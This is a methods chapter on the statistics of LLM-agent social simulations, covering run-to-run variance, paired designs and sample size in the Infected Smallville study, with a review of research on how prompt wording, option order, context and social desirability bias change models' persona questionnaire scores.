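Anyone with a complete log can rescore a simulation, but running the simulation again produces different numbers. The three runs of Infected Smallville already differed on 13 February, before any agent had read the news, even though they had the same 25 personas, map and prompts. The agents spent an average of 91 minutes in public places in the first run, 72 in the second and 90 in the third, and they held 106, 117 and 108 conversations. A researcher needs to know how large such differences are before attributing any change to the newspaper article.

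### Where the differences come from

One source is the random draw that turns probabilities into text. The model gives each possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with four tokens, in which the top token has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.45 at 2. The software then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and checks whose share of that interval it falls in. With the invented rating probabilities used earlier (0.1 for 5, 0.6 for 6 and 0.3 for 7), a number below 0.1 gives a rating of 5, one between 0.1 and 0.7 gives 6, and anything higher gives 7. The pseudo-random numbers come from a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed. So if the seed,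 the model, the context and the arithmetic all stay the same, the text does too.

At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated calls ought to match, but on commercial services they often don't. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds rounded numbers. The sums then differ in their last digits, which can swap two nearly tied tokens, and every later token depends on the changed text. The blog post *temperature zero is not determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. A bare rating is about one token long, so it should rarely change for this reason, but an agent's plans and written reasoning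 can easily be long enough to diverge.

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents software whose output does not depend on the batch, even above temperature zero if each request carries a seed. It runs about 34 per cent slower on average in this mode. Exact repetition lets researchers replay a run to find a fault, but it does not make the result more certain, because the run is still only one of many that the set-up could have produced. To measure how much those runs differ, the researcher has to change the seed.

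A provider may also update the model between runs. If a team completes all its control runs in March and all its swine flu runs in April, an update in between will look like an effect of the article. Running the two branches of each pair at the same time avoids this.

A simulation also has random draws outside the model, such as the one that decided whether two Smallville agents talked when they met. Over many meetings, the share that led to a conversation should match the average probability of talking. On 13 February of the third run, that average was 64.6 per cent, but the agents talked at only 57.0 per cent of their meetings.

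Small differences like these grow because agents affect one another. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token can change an agent's action, and therefore what the agent observes next. In a town, agents also observe what others have done. After reading the same article, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez postponed the party in the second and third swine flu runs but not in the first, which changed the evening for every agent who had planned to go. In the third run, Eddy Lin visited the café at about 2.30 p.m., and Isabella told him that she had postponed the party because of swine flu, which added a second reminder of the epidemic to his memories. Sam Moore had not heard about the postponement and went to the café that evening.

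Nearly all published simulations of this kind report a single run, which Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, compare to drawing conclusions from a single case study. They ran a simulated technology forum 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the results with 30 separate months of a real forum on the website Voat. Real months vary too, with the number of users ranging from 385 to 721 across the ten other months that the team used to calibrate the simulation. With only one run, nobody could tell whether a simulated month fell outside the human range because the simulation was wrong or because that run was unusual.

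### A model of the score

To separate these sources, a researcher can write each answer as a sum:

score = overall mean + condition + run + agent + item + residual

The condition term is the change due to the article, which the study is designed to measure. The run term is the amount by which all the agents in one run of the simulation score above or below the usual level, for instance because Isabella postponed the party. The agent term is one persona's lasting tendency, such as a cautious character's habit of rating every infection item highly in every run. The item term accounts for statements that everybody rates high or low. The residual is everything else, including sampling noise and any agent's unusual reaction to a particular item.

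Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. It treats the effect of condition as a fixed quantity to estimate, and the effects of run, agent and item as random draws from separate distributions, each with its own variance. Ordinary statistical software can fit it to a table with one row per answer and columns for condition, run, agent and item.

The model makes clear what extra agents can and cannot do. Suppose that A agents each answer I items. If the same agents answer the same items in both branches, the agent and item terms cancel out of the comparison between them. The remaining uncertainty in one run's average has the variance

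σ²(run) + σ²(residual) ÷ (A × I)

and averaging over R runs divides the whole expression by R. Say that the run term has a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the residual has one of 1 point (invented figures). With 25 agents and six items, the average for one run has a standard deviation of 0.13. Ten times as many agents would bring this down to 0.10, because the run term does not shrink. Ten runs with the original 25 agents would produce the same number of answers and bring it down to 0.04.

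In a paired design such as Infected Smallville, some of the variation between runs also cancels. The two branches of a run share the same 13 February, so a sociable first day affects both. Anything that happens after the split, including Isabella's decision, still affects the comparison.

### Why 25 agents are not 25 observations

The intraclass correlation, ρ, expresses how much the agents in one run have in common. It is the run variance as a share of the total:

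ρ = σ²(run) ÷ (σ²(run) + σ²(residual))

where the residual is now the variation between agents' scores within a run, after allowing for their personas. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish used for the resulting loss of information. A sample of n related observations has a design effect of 1 + ρ(n − 1), and dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For 25 agents and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the agents are worth about seven independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about two.

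Treating all 25 as independent is an error called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a simulated computer network that sends a million packets in one run. The million measurements all describe one experimental unit. The remedy is to reduce each run to one number and calculate the statistics across runs. For each Smallville measure, this leaves three numbers per branch, or three paired differences.

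The same error can arise at a higher level. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions converge, used many combinations of model, topic and social network but only three seeds. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions, their initial opinions and the networks that linked them, so combinations with the same seed shared a population. The study therefore claims only consistency across the combinations it ran. It also included solo runs, in which agents did not interact. Comparing these with group runs is a good way to find out how much of the variation comes from interaction.

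Elaborate statistics cannot make up for a small number of runs. According to *GYROval*, the usual corrections for grouped data need around 50 groups and understate the uncertainty when there are fewer. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time does so 8 to 12 per cent of the time. With three runs, it is safer to summarise each run as a single number.

Agents that answer a questionnaire in separate calls and never interact do not have this problem, because their answers are independent draws from the model, given their personas.

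### The Smallville scores, run by run

Choi and colleagues print the scale scores of every run, so readers can do this analysis on the published results. The disease-avoidance scores were 6.13, 6.17 and 6.35 with the swine flu article, and 3.43, 3.52 and 3.49 without it. The differences within pairs are 2.70, 2.65 and 2.86, with a mean of 2.74 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Dividing the standard deviation by √3 gives a standard error of 0.063. The 95 per cent interval is the mean plus or minus 4.30 times the standard error, where 4.30 is the multiplier for two degrees of freedom (the number of pairs minus one). The multiplier for a large sample is 1.96, so with only three pairs the interval is more than twice as wide for the same standard error. The following table gives the results for all four subscales, in points on the 1-to-7 scale.

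| Swine flu article minus no article | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease avoidance | 2.70 | 2.65 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.46 to 3.01 |
| Affiliation: group | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.21 to −0.17 |
| Affiliation: independence | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| Affiliation: exclusion concern | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

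The rise in disease avoidance is far larger than the variation between runs. Choi and colleagues report the rise as 2.78 because of the discrepancy in their swine flu mean. This error is tiny compared with the interval, but readers could not have detected it if the paper had published only the means.

The fall in the group score is small, at a fifth of a point, but very consistent across the three runs. The second run had the highest group score in both branches and the third run had the lowest in both, so comparing the branches within each run removes these differences between runs. An analysis that ignored the pairs would give an interval of −0.32 to −0.06, five times as wide as the paired interval. However, the paired interval is probably too narrow, because the three differences vary by no more than the rounding of the published scores. If the unrounded differences were −0.19, −0.21 and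 −0.17, the interval would be −0.24 to −0.14, which still excludes zero.

Pairing does not always narrow the interval. For disease avoidance, the two branches were barely correlated, and an unpaired analysis would give a slightly narrower interval, 2.53 to 2.94, because it has more degrees of freedom (four). Researchers should choose the analysis that fits the design before seeing which gives the better-looking result.

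The independence result is much less certain. Its interval only just excludes zero, with a p-value of about 0.04. Testing four subscales makes it more likely that at least one will cross the significance threshold by chance, and the simplest correction multiplies the p-value by four, to 0.16. The article may have made the agents want more time alone, but more runs would be needed to tell. The data show no clear change in exclusion concern, and rule out only changes larger than about 0.14 points.

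All of these intervals assume that the differences between pairs follow a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check that. A test that uses only the direction of each difference avoids the assumption, but with three pairs its p-value can't fall below 0.25, the probability that three fair coins all land the same way. With six pairs that all differed in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.03.

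The agents' behaviour varied much more from run to run than their scale scores did. The article reduced the time in public places by 98, 49 and 100 minutes per agent, a mean of 83 with an interval of 11 to 154. The number of conversations fell by 78, 42 and 87, a mean of 69 with an interval of 10 to 128. Within the swine flu branch, the time in public places ranged from 15 to 44 minutes, while the disease-avoidance score stayed between 6.13 and 6.35. One likely reason is that every agent in that branch had memories full of the epidemic by the end of the day, whatever had happened in the town. The stable score is therefore weak evidence that the simulation itself was stable.

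Choi and colleagues tested the type 2 diabetes article in only one run, so the same calculation cannot be done for it. In that run, the disease-avoidance score was 0.14 lower in the branch with the article than in the no-article branch. If this difference varies between runs about as much as the swine flu difference does, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.14.

### Choosing the number of runs

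The distance from the mean to either end of the interval is

half-width = t × s ÷ √R

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, R is the number of pairs, and t is the multiplier for R − 1 degrees of freedom. If s stays at the value seen in the three Smallville pairs, more pairs would give these half-widths:

| Pairs of runs | t | Independence score (points) | Time in public places (minutes) | Conversations |
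|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.25 | 72 | 59 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.12 | 36 | 30 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.07 | 21 | 17 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.05 | 13 | 11 |

Going from three pairs to five halves the width of the confidence interval, because √R rises and the critical value of t falls. Beyond ten pairs, the interval narrows slowly. Three pairs were enough to establish that the disease-avoidance score rises by more than two points, but far too few to estimate the fall in time spent in public places. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on the smallest difference that would matter to the conclusion. A team that cares about a tenth of a point on the independence subscale would need about ten pairs, while one that only wants to detect a full point could stop at three.

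With only three pairs, though, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With ten pairs, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. A small pilot can reveal faults in the program, but a team that uses it to plan the sample size should assume a larger standard deviation than the pilot's estimate.

Giarimpampa and colleagues ran each model ten times in their survey of simulated security experts, because research shows that most of the gains in stability and accuracy from combining a model's repeated answers to a question come within the first five to ten answers. Ten runs is a reasonable default for a questionnaire without interaction, but it isn't automatically enough for a simulated town, where a single decision can alter a whole run and the outcome is often a small difference between conditions.

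A team should fix the number of runs, or at least a target width for the interval, in advance. If it keeps adding runs until a difference becomes significant, it will eventually get a significant result even where no difference exists. It should also report every completed run. That includes the two swine flu runs without a party, which are part of what the set-up produces even if a researcher measuring attendance might see them as failures.

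Each agent can also answer the scale several times from the same saved state. These extra calls take little compute compared with simulating two days of town life, and they reduce the sampling noise in the run's score. They don't reduce the run term, so they cannot replace further runs.

### What repeated-run studies have found

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, measured how much scores vary when nothing but chance changes. They gave seven models a persona with high, moderate or low signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), each worded in three equivalent ways, or no persona at all. They ran every combination 50 times, in separate conversations. In each one the model wrote an account of a working day and filled in a 12-item ADHD scale with totals from 0 to 36. The analysis of the 3,473 usable conversations followed the same logic as the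 model above:

score = overall mean + persona + model + prompt + residual

Persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in the self-reported scores, prompt wording for 0.5 per cent and choice of model for 0.3 per cent. The residual, which includes the differences between identical runs, was 6.8 per cent.

That is good evidence that a model follows a clear persona consistently. But the 92.3 per cent depends on how far apart the personas are. The low persona averaged 1.2 on the scale and the high persona 29.0, because the descriptions specified how strong the symptoms were. Among personas only a few points apart, the same residual would make up a much larger share of the variance. Scores varied most where the prompt gave the least direction. The standard deviation was 1.5 points for the low persona, 2.6 for the high persona, 4.0 for the moderate persona and 4.5 with no persona.

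The residual also contains more than chance variation. For the moderate persona, the average score was 15.1 when the prompt described the symptoms with numerical ratings and 21.1 when it described them in words. For the high persona, the ratings gave the higher score, 30.1 against 28.2. Because these effects run in opposite directions, they partly cancel in a statistical model that allows each prompt only one overall effect, and the remainder goes into the residual. A researcher who sees a small prompt term should therefore check each persona separately before concluding that wording doesn't matter. The standard deviation also differed between language models. For the moderate persona, it was 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.25 for GPT OSS, so a number of runs sufficient for one model may be far too small for another.

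In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran each conversation for 18 turns and gave the scale after turns 6, 12 and 18. The high persona's self-reported score rose by only 0.2 points, while the score that three other models gave it, judging only from what it had said, fell by 3.5 points. As in Smallville, the questionnaire answers were more stable than the behaviour.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that when personality tests were repeated, the models' scores varied significantly more than people's and depended more on what else was in the input. This may not conflict with the results of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, who also found the most variation when the models had no persona. A detailed description leaves the model less room to give a different answer each time.

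Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 answer as the chief financial officers who had taken part in a long-running US business survey. The model rated its optimism about the economy from 0 to 100, three times for each of 6,075 real survey responses. About 96 per cent of the variance was between the survey responses being simulated, and only 4 per cent came from repeated calls with the same prompt. The typical standard deviation between calls was 2.2 points. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate the reliability of an average of n calls:

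reliability of the average = n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

where ICC is the intraclass correlation for a single call, here 0.958. For three calls the result is about 0.985, so they averaged the three and treated the remaining noise as negligible. (This intraclass correlation groups calls by respondent, so a high value is good news, whereas a high value for agents grouped by run means that they are far from independent.)

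As in Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study, the result depends on how much the simulated people differ. The prompts covered 24 years of economic ups and downs and, for many respondents, included their earlier ratings. The model's scores were much closer together for respondents with no earlier ratings, so random differences between calls would probably account for a larger share of the variance in that group. The three calls also came from one block of runs that began on 21 April 2026, so they can't show how a later version of the model would answer.

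Results from the security surveys were more mixed. Giarimpampa and colleagues had each model answer ten times as each of six individual experts, and the answers for the same expert overlapped only partly, even for the most stable models. When they asked for the answers of a group of 20 practitioners, repeated runs gave almost identical distributions. A group average can be stable even when individual answers vary between runs, so a claim about what one agent "believes" needs more repetition than a claim about the group.

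### What more runs cannot settle

The error in a simulated average has two parts:

simulated mean − human mean = (simulated mean − model's long-run mean) + (model's long-run mean − human mean)

The first part shrinks in proportion to 1/√R as the number of runs, R, grows, but the second does not depend on R. A narrow interval around the Smallville scores therefore shows that another run with the same model and prompts would give a similar score. It does not show whether frightened people would give that score, or how much their answers would change after reading the article.

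In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 each of 14 studies about 1,000 times. The studies came from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. The researchers could not carry out the planned analysis for six of the 14 studies, because the model gave the same answer almost every time to a question on which people disagree. For example, in 99.6 per cent of the 1,030 runs that answered a question about political orientation, the model chose the most strongly conservative option.

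Even in the eight studies that did produce enough variation, precise estimates could still be wrong. One study asked participants to imagine being a student in class and estimate how likely the teacher was to call on them. In Many Labs 2, people thought this was slightly more likely when they imagined not having prepared, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. GPT-3.5 gave a difference of 2.49 standard deviations in the opposite direction, with an interval from −2.68 to −2.29. Thousands more runs would have narrowed this interval without correcting the error.

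That figure is also large partly because researchers standardise effects by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the answers, and one model's answers may vary very little. In another of the studies, on how generous a gift seems, the effect was 0.78 standard deviations in people and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. Dividing the Smallville rise of 2.74 points by the standard deviation of its paired differences would give an effect of about 25, which is meaningless as a measure of human psychology. It is better to report simulated effects in points on the scale.

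Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, compare repeated prompting to asking the same participant a question again and again. They gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times, with the settings that allowed the most variation. The variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than among people from 19 populations, depending on the value. These results come from a model that is now several generations old, and neither study gave it a different persona for each run. But in the experiment described at the start, a newer chat model also gave the same answer in all 200 repeated calls, and personas add only the differences between people that the model associates with the persona descriptions.

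Giarimpampa and colleagues had each model they tested reproduce the results of eight editions of a yearly survey of security staff, published between 2017 and 2025, with ten runs per edition. In every year, repeated runs of one model differed least from each other, different models differed more, and the models differed most from the real respondents. Additional runs would have reduced only the smallest of these differences.

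## Testing the answers against changes in wording, order and format

Repeated runs show how much a score varies when the prompt stays the same, but their average applies only to that prompt. The average may change if a researcher reverses the order of the answer options, or asks how well a statement describes the agent instead of how much the agent agrees with it. Researchers can test for this by keeping the persona, memories and scenario fixed, presenting the questionnaire in several equivalent ways, and measuring how much the scores change.

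### What to change, and what to compare it with

For the disease-avoidance items, the changes worth testing include these:

| Feature | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Item order | Shuffle the disease-avoidance items among the affiliation items |
| Item wording | "I stay away from people and places that could make me ill" for "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases" |
| Option order | Print the scale from 7 down to 1, with each number keeping its meaning |
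| Option labels | Use the letters a to g in place of the numbers 1 to 7 |
| Instruction | "Choose the number that fits you best" for "Rate how far you agree" |
| Reasoning | Ask for a rating alone, or for a short explanation first |
| Earlier conversation | Put each item in a fresh request, or keep earlier items and answers in the context |

Shuffling the items matters only if the model's earlier answers are in its context, so a researcher who sends one item per request can skip it. Varying whether the model reasons before answering, or what conversation comes before the questionnaire, changes more than the presentation, but a conclusion about how people react to an epidemic should not depend on these either.

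The researcher has to compare any shift with the run-to-run variance. If each version of the prompt runs R times, the averages of the versions will differ a little by chance:

variance between versions = σ²(wording) + σ²(run) ÷ R

Only what remains after subtracting the second term is due to the wording.

A shift in scores between versions of the questionnaire also has to be compared with the effect under study. In Infected Smallville, both branches received the same questionnaire, so a version that raised every disease-avoidance score by half a point would leave the difference between the branches unchanged. A version would change that difference if it moved one branch more than the other, for instance because scores in one were already close to the maximum of 7. The researcher should therefore calculate the difference between branches separately for each version and see how much it varies.

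### From three prompts to two million answers

In an early test, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) compared the prompts that three previous studies had used to measure the personality of language models, changing only the scales so that all three had five points. One prompt lettered the options, another numbered them, and the third asked for a score from 1 to 5. As they report in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, they gave 300 Big Five items to ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The three prompts produced different scores for almost every trait, and reversing the direction of the scale also changed many scores. People's personality scores do not depend on that direction, according to the human studies they cite. They also point out that nobody can tell which prompt is most accurate, because a question about a model's own personality has no correct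 answer to check against.

Those models are now several generations old. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes a much larger test called PERSIST. According to the abstract, the test collected more than two million answers from 25 open models with between 1 and 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The methods section lists 29 models, including two of Anthropic's Claude models that were used only in the reasoning tests. The questionnaires were the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Both use five-point scales.

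In the main test, each model received the questions one at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still in its context. Tosato and colleagues repeated this for 250 random question orders at temperature zero, so that nearly all the variation would come from the order. They calculated the standard deviation of the answers to each question, which exceeded 0.3 points even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. For example, a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that question.

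A change of 0.3 points on a five-point scale is equivalent, in proportion to scale length, to 0.45 points on the FSMI's seven-point scale. The average of a six-item subscale would then vary by about 0.18 points if the items shifted independently, and by up to 0.45 if they all shifted together. The affiliation differences in Infected Smallville were between 0.02 and 0.28 points, so a change of item order could produce differences this large. The rise of 2.74 points in disease avoidance is far larger than item order would produce under either assumption.

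Larger models varied less, which is some reassurance about current ones. But Tosato and colleagues note that larger models also gave more extreme scores, often beyond the usual human range, and that answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Some of the other changes had results that few researchers would have guessed:

- Paraphrasing the items increased the variation beyond that from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not reliably in the 19 smaller ones.
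- Keeping the earlier conversation reduced the variation in the same four large models and increased it in the small ones.
- Written reasoning increased the variation in most models.
- Rewriting items about human feelings to suit a chatbot ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") made no significant difference.

The reasoning tests ran at a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work badly at zero. The variation in their answers therefore includes sampling noise as well as order effects. With reasoning, most of the Qwen and GPT-OSS models assigned higher probabilities to the ratings they chose, even though those ratings varied more between runs. A rating may therefore be unstable even when a model gives it a probability of 95 per cent.

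### Why other studies find stable scores

These results seem to conflict with those of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, who found that the persona explained 92.3 per cent of the variance in self-reported scores and the wording of the prompt only 0.5 per cent. But the two studies varied and measured different things. Tosato and colleagues mostly shuffled questions for a model playing a plain assistant and measured how much single answers varied. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues reworded the persona and compared the effect with the differences between personas that specified low, moderate or high symptoms of ADHD.

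Those personas lie so far apart that a wording effect with a standard deviation of 3 points, on a scale with a range of 36, would make up only about 4 per cent of the total variance. The averages for the moderate persona's three equivalent descriptions did vary by about this much, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, or 9 per cent of the scale's range. The 0.3 points in PERSIST are 7.5 per cent of the range of its scale.

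The wording shifts in the "stable" study were therefore at least as large as those in the "unstable" one. The 92.3 per cent is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether agents keep to their characters, but for detecting a difference of a quarter of a point between two branches, the size of the shift in points matters more than its share of the variance.

### Instructions and option labels

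Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, varied four parts of the prompt in one design: the persona's wording, the instruction, the item's wording and the option labels. They wrote or collected five equivalent versions of each part and combined them in every possible way, making 625 prompts for each pairing of an item with one of five personas. They gave these prompts to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the five answer options. To compare two prompts, they measured how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if one prompt gives the ratings 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a fifth of the probability has to move two points, so the distance is 0.4.

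On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 points, depending on the model. In most models the instruction and the option labels moved the answers further than paraphrases of the persona or the item did. Researchers tend to worry about the wording of items, but by this evidence they should test "1 to 5" against "A to E" first. Schwager and colleagues then calculated, for each item,

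artifact share = wording ÷ (wording + persona)

where each term is the share of the variation that those parts of the prompt explain. It exceeded 50 per cent for a substantial share of items, and for some items even in the 14-billion-parameter models.

That result probably overstates the problem for a typical simulation. The models were small, and the personas, drawn from a general collection, may have included little about the traits in question. Schwager and colleagues also relied on next-token probabilities, which Ahnert and colleagues found to be the method most sensitive to changes in labels and order. This last objection is not decisive, though, because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that scores from probabilities and from 30 sampled runs were almost identical (r = 0.999) in the seven models that allowed the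 comparison.

The effect of option order may be smaller than the older work suggests. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, found that reversing the options raised scores by an average of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.13. On the FSMI's scale, the average increase is about a tenth of a point. But shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in an average across models, so the researcher still has to test the model in use. Where options carry letters, a model may also prefer one letter, so *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) labels "Favor" A in one version and B in the other to cancel out that preference.

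A paraphrase can also become a different question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* includes two sets of items for the same traits, one of direct statements and one of short scenarios. Across models, scores from the two sets were practically uncorrelated (r = −0.067). A researcher who paraphrases FSMI items should therefore keep the sentence form and meaning, have at least one other person check the paraphrases, and include the original wording among the versions.

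Changes in wording affect agents' behaviour as well as their ratings. In Park and colleagues' original town, the model answered yes or no when asked whether an agent should start a conversation. Choi and colleagues found these yes-or-no answers too sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so they replaced them with a rating from 0 to 10. When a model is nearly undecided, a slight change in its probabilities can turn a yes into a no, but it usually moves a rating by only about a point.

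### Earlier answers in the context

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE* (Context-Aware Personality Evaluation), studied how seeing its previous answers affects a model's responses. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, either with each item in a separate conversation or with all the items in one. For each feature of the prompt, they ran the questionnaire three times, with a different version of that feature each time, and counted the items that got the same score in all three runs. The table gives the percentage of such items for two of the larger models.

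| What differed between the three runs | GPT-4 Turbo, separate | GPT-4 Turbo, one conversation | Llama 3.1 405B, separate | Llama 3.1 405B, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 95.8 |
| Temperature | 70.8 | 90.0 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Option wording | 69.2 | 92.5 | 61.7 | 36.7 |
| Option order | 45.0 | 90.8 | 54.2 | 66.7 |
| Instruction | 52.5 | 32.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
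| Item paraphrase | 54.2 | 85.0 | 54.2 | 63.3 |

The top row is the run-to-run baseline. With separate conversations, changing the order of the options cut GPT-4 Turbo's agreement from 84.2 to 45.0 per cent, far more than chance variation between runs. Using a single conversation raised agreement in most cases, but not when the instructions changed. It made the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, less consistent for three of the five features, which fits the finding in PERSIST that conversation history harms small models.

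Models answer more consistently when they take a questionnaire in one conversation, partly because they imitate their earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues showed this with models that had chosen the neutral option only two or three times in 120 items. When the researchers changed every previous answer in the conversation to neutral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose that option 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. This supports Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's hypothesis that a model reuses its early ratings.

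Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made the two GPT models' scores more consistent, but it also changed their personality profiles considerably. To find out which profiles were better, Sandhan and colleagues had the models play 32 well-known fictional characters whose traits human annotators had already rated. With the conversation kept, exact agreement between runs rose from about 35 to about 50 per cent, but accuracy improved only slightly. The average error against the human ratings fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

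### Answers that make a good impression

Having more items in the context can also push a model's answers towards those that others will approve of. People tend to answer surveys this way too, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new chat for each batch. When the batch size rose from one item to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the approved end of all five traits. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Every model they tested showed the bias, and it was stronger in the larger and more recent ones.

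Imitation of earlier answers might explain why ratings drift together, but not why they drift towards socially desirable answers. Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the model recognising that it is being tested. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Even with a single item, telling GPT-4 in the prompt that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers about as much as giving it five items at once. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that models pick up this tendency from their training text and from the final stage of training on human feedback.

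Shuffling and paraphrasing the items did not remove the bias. Reversing the wording of every item cut the average shift to 0.37 points, so a tendency to agree with everything cannot fully explain the bias.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found the same bias in simulated opinion surveys. All three models it tested overrepresented socially approved answers compared with respondents to the American National Election Studies. GPT-4.1-mini, which ran the agents in Infected Smallville, came closest to the human answers.

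Newer models remain easy to push in this direction. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave 50 personas with known personality profiles to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each persona answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make a really good impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted scores significantly for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers then paired statements of equal social desirability and asked the models which statement in each pair fitted the persona better. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant, although the scores matched the intended profiles somewhat less well.

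This experiment shows the effect of an instruction but does not show how far models drift without one. It is still a good reason to remove phrases about evaluation or impressions from a questionnaire prompt. The paired format is less useful for the FSMI because paired ratings could not be compared with the published human averages.

In the Smallville study, a pull towards socially approved answers is most likely to have distorted the group-affiliation scores, since wanting to get along with others is a very acceptable thing to say. These scores were above 6 in both branches, and the pull could have held them there and hidden part of a real fall after the swine flu article. Sending these items one at a time, and then all together, would be an easy way to test this.

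### Choosing the version that works

A researcher who can choose among a dozen reasonable versions of a prompt has a dozen chances to get the expected result. Psychologists call this freedom analytic flexibility. It is a problem even for honest researchers, who may decide that a version works because its answer looks sensible.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins tested how much the choice of model and settings changes simulated questionnaire results. Eighty-five people had completed one scale on the belief that people get what they deserve and another on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans, and their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people with 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three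 ways of dividing the items between requests. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link in either direction. The most accurate configuration, with GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

The human correlation is uncertain because the sample had only 85 people (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.45). Cummins found that one half of the human sample predicted the other about as badly as a typical configuration did. But sampling noise in the models cannot explain the spread across configurations, which was just as wide among those run at temperature zero.

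Cummins also used newer models, in 66 configurations, to repeat the third test in "Out of One, Many", in which GPT-3 predicted one survey answer from the others. Argyle and colleagues' own data gave a correlation of 0.72 between the human and simulated patterns of association. In Cummins's repeat, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 configurations that produced enough usable answers. Good performance in one test did not carry over to another. GPT-3.5 with full demographic detail at a temperature of 1.5 was the best configuration in this test but among the poorer ones at recovering the link between the two scales.

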